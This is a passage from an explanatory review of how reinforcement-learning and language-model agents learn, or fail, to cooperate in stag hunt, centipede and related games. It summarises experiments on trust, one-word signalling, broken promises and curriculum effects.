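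In the six-move example, cooperation would unravel from the last move backwards. Player 2 occasionally stops at the sixth move by chance and learns that stopping yields 7 instead of 6. Once player 2 stops there regularly, the average value to player 1 of passing at the fifth move falls towards 5, so player 1 learns to stop at the fifth move. The same process then repeats at each earlier move, back to the first.

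Cooperation can last if the learners never explore. Jehiel and Samet point out that such learners, if they value each move only by its latest payoff, can repeat any outcome forever when their initial values favour it. Two of them could keep passing to the end in every round, but only because neither ever discovers that stopping would bring a higher payoff.

*A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) found, in data from an earlier experiment, that human players also move towards stopping early with practice. But learning doesn't always converge. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023), each player chooses a time to leave and gains by leaving slightly before the other, unless the other already leaves early. When players respond strongly to differences in payoff, their choices can cycle. Small random errors in carrying out the chosen time make the process more stable.

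Chatterji and Acar trained PPO agents and Q-learners on a much longer centipede game, in which two agents that never stop each earn 100.5 points. PPO agents averaged 42 points and Q-learners with the simplest kind of random exploration averaged 35, both with very large variation. The Q-learners' mean and standard deviation are consistent with about a third of the episodes running to the end and the rest stopping almost immediately.

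Most of these pairs probably stopped early because they never reached cooperation, rather than because it unravelled as backward induction predicts. The player with the last move gets 100.5 whether it stops or passes, so it gains nothing by stopping. Passing throughout is therefore also an equilibrium, although Chatterji and Acar treat stopping at once as the optimal strategy. Their account of the learning process suggests that the early stops result from too little exploration. When both agents act at random, they get past each stage only a quarter of the time, so they almost never experience the large payoffs later in the game.

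Another group of Q-learners, which explored by choosing actions at random but favored those with higher estimated values, averaged 1.7 points late in training and 30 in evaluation. If the evaluation turned exploration off, some of these agents had learned to cooperate, but their random moves kept ending the game early during training.

### Which failures come from fear and which from temptation

To tell the two apart, we can ask what the agent would do if its partner were certain to cooperate:

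| Failure | Best choice with a fully reliable partner | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early or never starting in Escalation | Follow | Fear |
| Shorter streaks in Escalation because of noise | Follow | Fear, with good reason |
| Stopping at the last move of the six-move centipede game | Stop | Temptation |
| Stopping at its earlier moves | Pass | Fear of a later stop |
| The first attacks in standard Agar.io | Attack, if the immediate gain outweighs later joint hunting | Temptation |
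| Keeping apart afterwards | Hunt together | Fear of another attack |

(At the fifth move of the centipede game, player 1 gets 6 either way if player 2 is certain to pass, so passing is only as good as stopping.)

In both the centipede game and Agar.io, cooperation starts to break down when an agent is tempted to defect, and the breakdown spreads as agents fear that others will defect. In the centipede game, the extra point player 2 can gain by defecting at the last move is enough to make every earlier pass unsafe. In Escalation, an agent at the last step still earns more by following a reliable partner than by leaving, so backward induction does not rule out cooperation.

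Fear and temptation also call for different remedies. Temporary help can be enough against fear, because the agents' own rewards favour cooperation once each agent is reliable. Help against temptation has to last, unless future cooperation is worth more than the immediate gain from leaving. That exception matters in repeated games. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes pairs of Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma that cooperate a lot, a little or not at all, depending on their learning parameters. The exception may also explain why the fine-tuned Agar.io agents kept hunting together after the reward for eating each other returned.

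## Language-model agents in stag hunt games

Nearly all the agents discussed so far began training with roughly random policies. With an agent built on a large language model, a program describes the game to the model in words or pictures, and the model replies with an action. The model needs no training on the game itself, because it has already learned from its training text what a stag hunt is and how people tend to behave when they depend on each other. Even its first move therefore reflects an expectation about its partner, rather than a random policy.

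How much two language models trust each other at the start could decide the outcome in Escalation. In the simple model with k = 0.9, learning strengthens following only when agents already follow more than 83% of the time, and untrained agents follow far less often than that. Two language models that read the rules and trusted each other could start above that level, while two suspicious ones could start near zero. The studies below all used games other than Escalation.

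### Monster-Hunt from a picture

In *VS-BENCH*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on ten games, including Monster-Hunt with the same rewards as in Tang and colleagues' version. At each step, the model sees a picture of the grid and a table of the reward for each event, and replies with a move in words. Both players are copies of the same model.

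Xu and colleagues averaged the returns over ten episodes and rescaled them so that random play scores 0, and walking to the middle square and waiting there for the monster scores 100. The unscaled returns for these are −20.2 and 176.2 points per episode, so a model that avoided the monster and ate nothing would earn 0 points and score about 10. Scores above 100 are possible, since Tang and colleagues found that walking towards the monster together is better than waiting.

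The paper describes a clear preference for eight of the models (± shows the variation between episodes):

| Model | Version | Score | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 24.0 ± 3.2 | Apples |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 preview | 21.5 ± 6.0 | Apples |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | February 2025 | 19.9 ± 3.5 | Apples |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 19.6 ± 25.7 | Joint hunt |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | April 2025 | 17.2 ± 11.3 | Joint hunt |
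| Qwen-VL-Max | April 2025 | 13.2 ± 20.2 | Joint hunt |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 11.2 ± 5.6 | Apples |
| Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | March 2025 | 7.8 ± 6.3 | Joint hunt |

The highest score among the fifteen in this game was 24.9, while the 26 students who played it averaged 66.0. All the model versions date from April 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

Models that preferred the joint hunt didn't earn more than those that preferred apples, and three of the four had much more variable results. We would expect this if they sometimes caught the monster together and sometimes met it alone.

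The low scores reflect both trust and the difficulty of reading the picture. When Xu and colleagues replaced the picture with a text description, o3's score rose from 24.0 to 45.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 21.5 to 50.4.

Instructing both players to cooperate by going to the bottom-left corner, waiting for each other and letting the monster come helped less. With pictures, o3 then earned 54.3 points per episode and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.0, which correspond to scores of about 38 and 36. (The paper's table mislabels these columns.) On average the monster has to walk 4 squares to a corner and only 2.4 to the middle, so perfect execution would earn roughly 105 points. Even with an agreed plan, the models earned only about half of that.

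The models also had trouble predicting other players' next moves. In a separate test on recorded games, o3 was correct 57.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.8%, compared with 29.3% for random guessing. In one example, a model expected a player to step up to an apple and overlooked the monster just beyond it.

### One word before the hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a stag hunt without a grid, so the models only have to choose between stag and hare. Four players make this choice in each of three rounds. If all four pick stag, each gets 10 points. A player who picks hare always gets 3, and one who picks stag gets 0 if anyone else picks hare. Picking stag therefore has the higher expected score if the chance that all three others pick it is above 30%. If they choose independently, each has to be more than about 67% likely to pick stag.

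The players were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. When the four models played together without messages, the cooperation rate was 0%. When each could first broadcast a single non-binding word, the rate rose to 96.7%. In groups of two pairs, with each pair from one model family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%.

Madmoun and Lahlou explain that the models understood the value of a signal, settled on a shared one and trusted each other to keep to it. In cooperative rounds, 73% of the messages were the word "stag". Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action. Models from the same family may have coordinated better without messages because similar training gave them similar tendencies.

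The payoffs also help make the messages believable. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so no player gains by tricking the others into hunting stag. Escalation has the same property. In the background table's game, by contrast, a hare hunter gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 1 if it doesn't, so it can gain by falsely promising to hunt stag.

Hunting stag requires more trust in larger groups. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) sets up a stag hunt for ten language-model agents, in which a successful stag hunt pays 20 and a hare pays 12. If the agents decide independently, hunting stag is worthwhile for one of them only when each of the others is at least about 94% likely to do the same.

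### Broken promises and hidden messages

In a follow-up, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested whether this cooperation lasts. They used the same payoffs and the same four models, but the groups played five rounds and could see everything that had happened earlier. In some groups, the experimenters replaced one model with a simple program that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare, either every time or half the time. The table shows how often the remaining models hunted stag:

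| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Program always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Program hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

When the program always hunts hare, no stag hunt can succeed, so the right response is to give up on stag. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually did so and earned 2.42 points per round, while Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag and earned 0.45.

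When the program hunts hare only half the time, the group does worse by giving up on stag. If the three models had all kept hunting stag, half their hunts would have succeeded, for an average of 5 points per round. Instead they averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they would have got by always hunting hare. They reached cooperation but abandoned it because of the risk that a hunt would fail.

El Mir and colleagues also ran groups that included GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four-player groups with a program that always hunted hare, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched permanently to hare in all 17 of its trials. GPT-4o often hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. In one trial, one reason it gave was that the players had capitalised "stag" differently.

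Another experiment had no traitor, but each player could see only its two neighbours' messages. When the prompt told players about this limit, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the prompt did not mention it, all four hunted stag in every round. El Mir and colleagues suggest that telling players about the hidden messages makes them worry about what the unseen players intend.

The prompts differed in other ways too. The version that disclosed the limits also asked players to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other version left out the number of players. The wording may have caused some of the suspicion. But because the payoffs were identical, the change must have come from the players' expectations.

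Designers can also try to set a model's attitude to risk through the prompt. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) adds the sentence "You are risk averse" to a stag hunt prompt and counts how often the model picks stag rather than hare in 15 decisions.

### A curriculum that taught pessimism

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested whether experience with simpler games would help models cooperate. The final game was a ten-round public goods game rather than a stag hunt. In each round, four players choose how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one it contributes. Players can then pay to reduce each other's earnings.

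The full curriculum began with a two-player prisoner's dilemma, followed by a four-player one and a short public goods game without punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson, which the experimenters added to the players' prompts. The models' weights never changed. These are the average earnings per player in the final game:

| Preparation | Tokens earned |
|---|---|
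| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| Same games in random order | 182.0 |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 |
| Full curriculum with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

Players who contributed nothing and punished nobody would have earned 200. Contributions can only raise the group's total, so the full-curriculum groups must have lost tokens through punishment.

Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the harm to the lessons, because the same games did no harm when the lessons contained only generic advice. The lessons recommended defection, which is the rational choice in a very short prisoner's dilemma, and the models then applied that advice to a longer game where cooperation could work. They call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined after the full curriculum, but in less than 5% after neutral lessons. They didn't test a curriculum that began with coordination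 games, which might have had the opposite effect.

One-word messages had mixed results in the public goods game. With a multiplier of 1.6, they raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered earnings, because other players exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. With a multiplier of 4, they raised contributions from 55% to 100% and increased earnings slightly. Messages worked better at the higher multiplier, where a player gets back every token it contributes and so gains nothing by holding back. Escalation likewise offers a player no gain from defecting while its partner cooperates.

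### Newer models and growing stakes

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including two stag hunts and two centipede games. The models' coordination scores were similar, between 0.62 and 0.85. This score doesn't measure how often the models hunted stag, because it combines the stag hunts with four other games, including matching pennies, where the players have opposite interests.

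In games where a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the models differed much more. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 of ten-round games and never in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. In Escalation, defecting in the last round against a reliable partner wouldn't increase an agent's reward.

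Results for older models are a poor guide to how newer models behave in these games. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

Models also differ in games where the main problem is coordination. *When Agents Lie* (2026) includes a weakest-link game, similar to the one in which Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents failed. In groups where every agent was the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 5.00 every time, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.44 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62.

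The centipede game is the closest match to Escalation's growing stakes. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses two six-move versions and reads the model's probabilities of stopping and passing at each move instead of estimating them from repeated play. The same method could measure how likely a language model is to follow at each streak length in Escalation before any training.

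### From prompting to training

In the prompting experiments, a model that switches from stag to hare is responding to the history in its prompt, and its weights stay the same. These results support the view that expectations about a partner can determine which equilibrium agents reach. They provide little evidence about policy gradient learning, in which an agent trained from scratch starts with no understanding of the word "stag" and has to build its expectations from its own early rewards and losses.

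*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes language models partly by reinforcement learning on simple matrix games. The models rarely settled on a Nash equilibrium before fine-tuning, but did so much more often afterwards. In games that require coordination, the fine-tuned models tended to settle consistently on one equilibrium. But both players hunting hare is also an equilibrium in a stag hunt, so this consistency doesn't show that training leads to the better outcome, where both hunt stag.

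A direct test would be to measure how often two language models follow in Escalation, then train them on the game's reward. If the simple model is right, when k = 0.9, pairs that initially follow well over 83% of the time should learn to follow more reliably, while pairs that start well below that rate should learn to leave, even though both understood the rules from the start.
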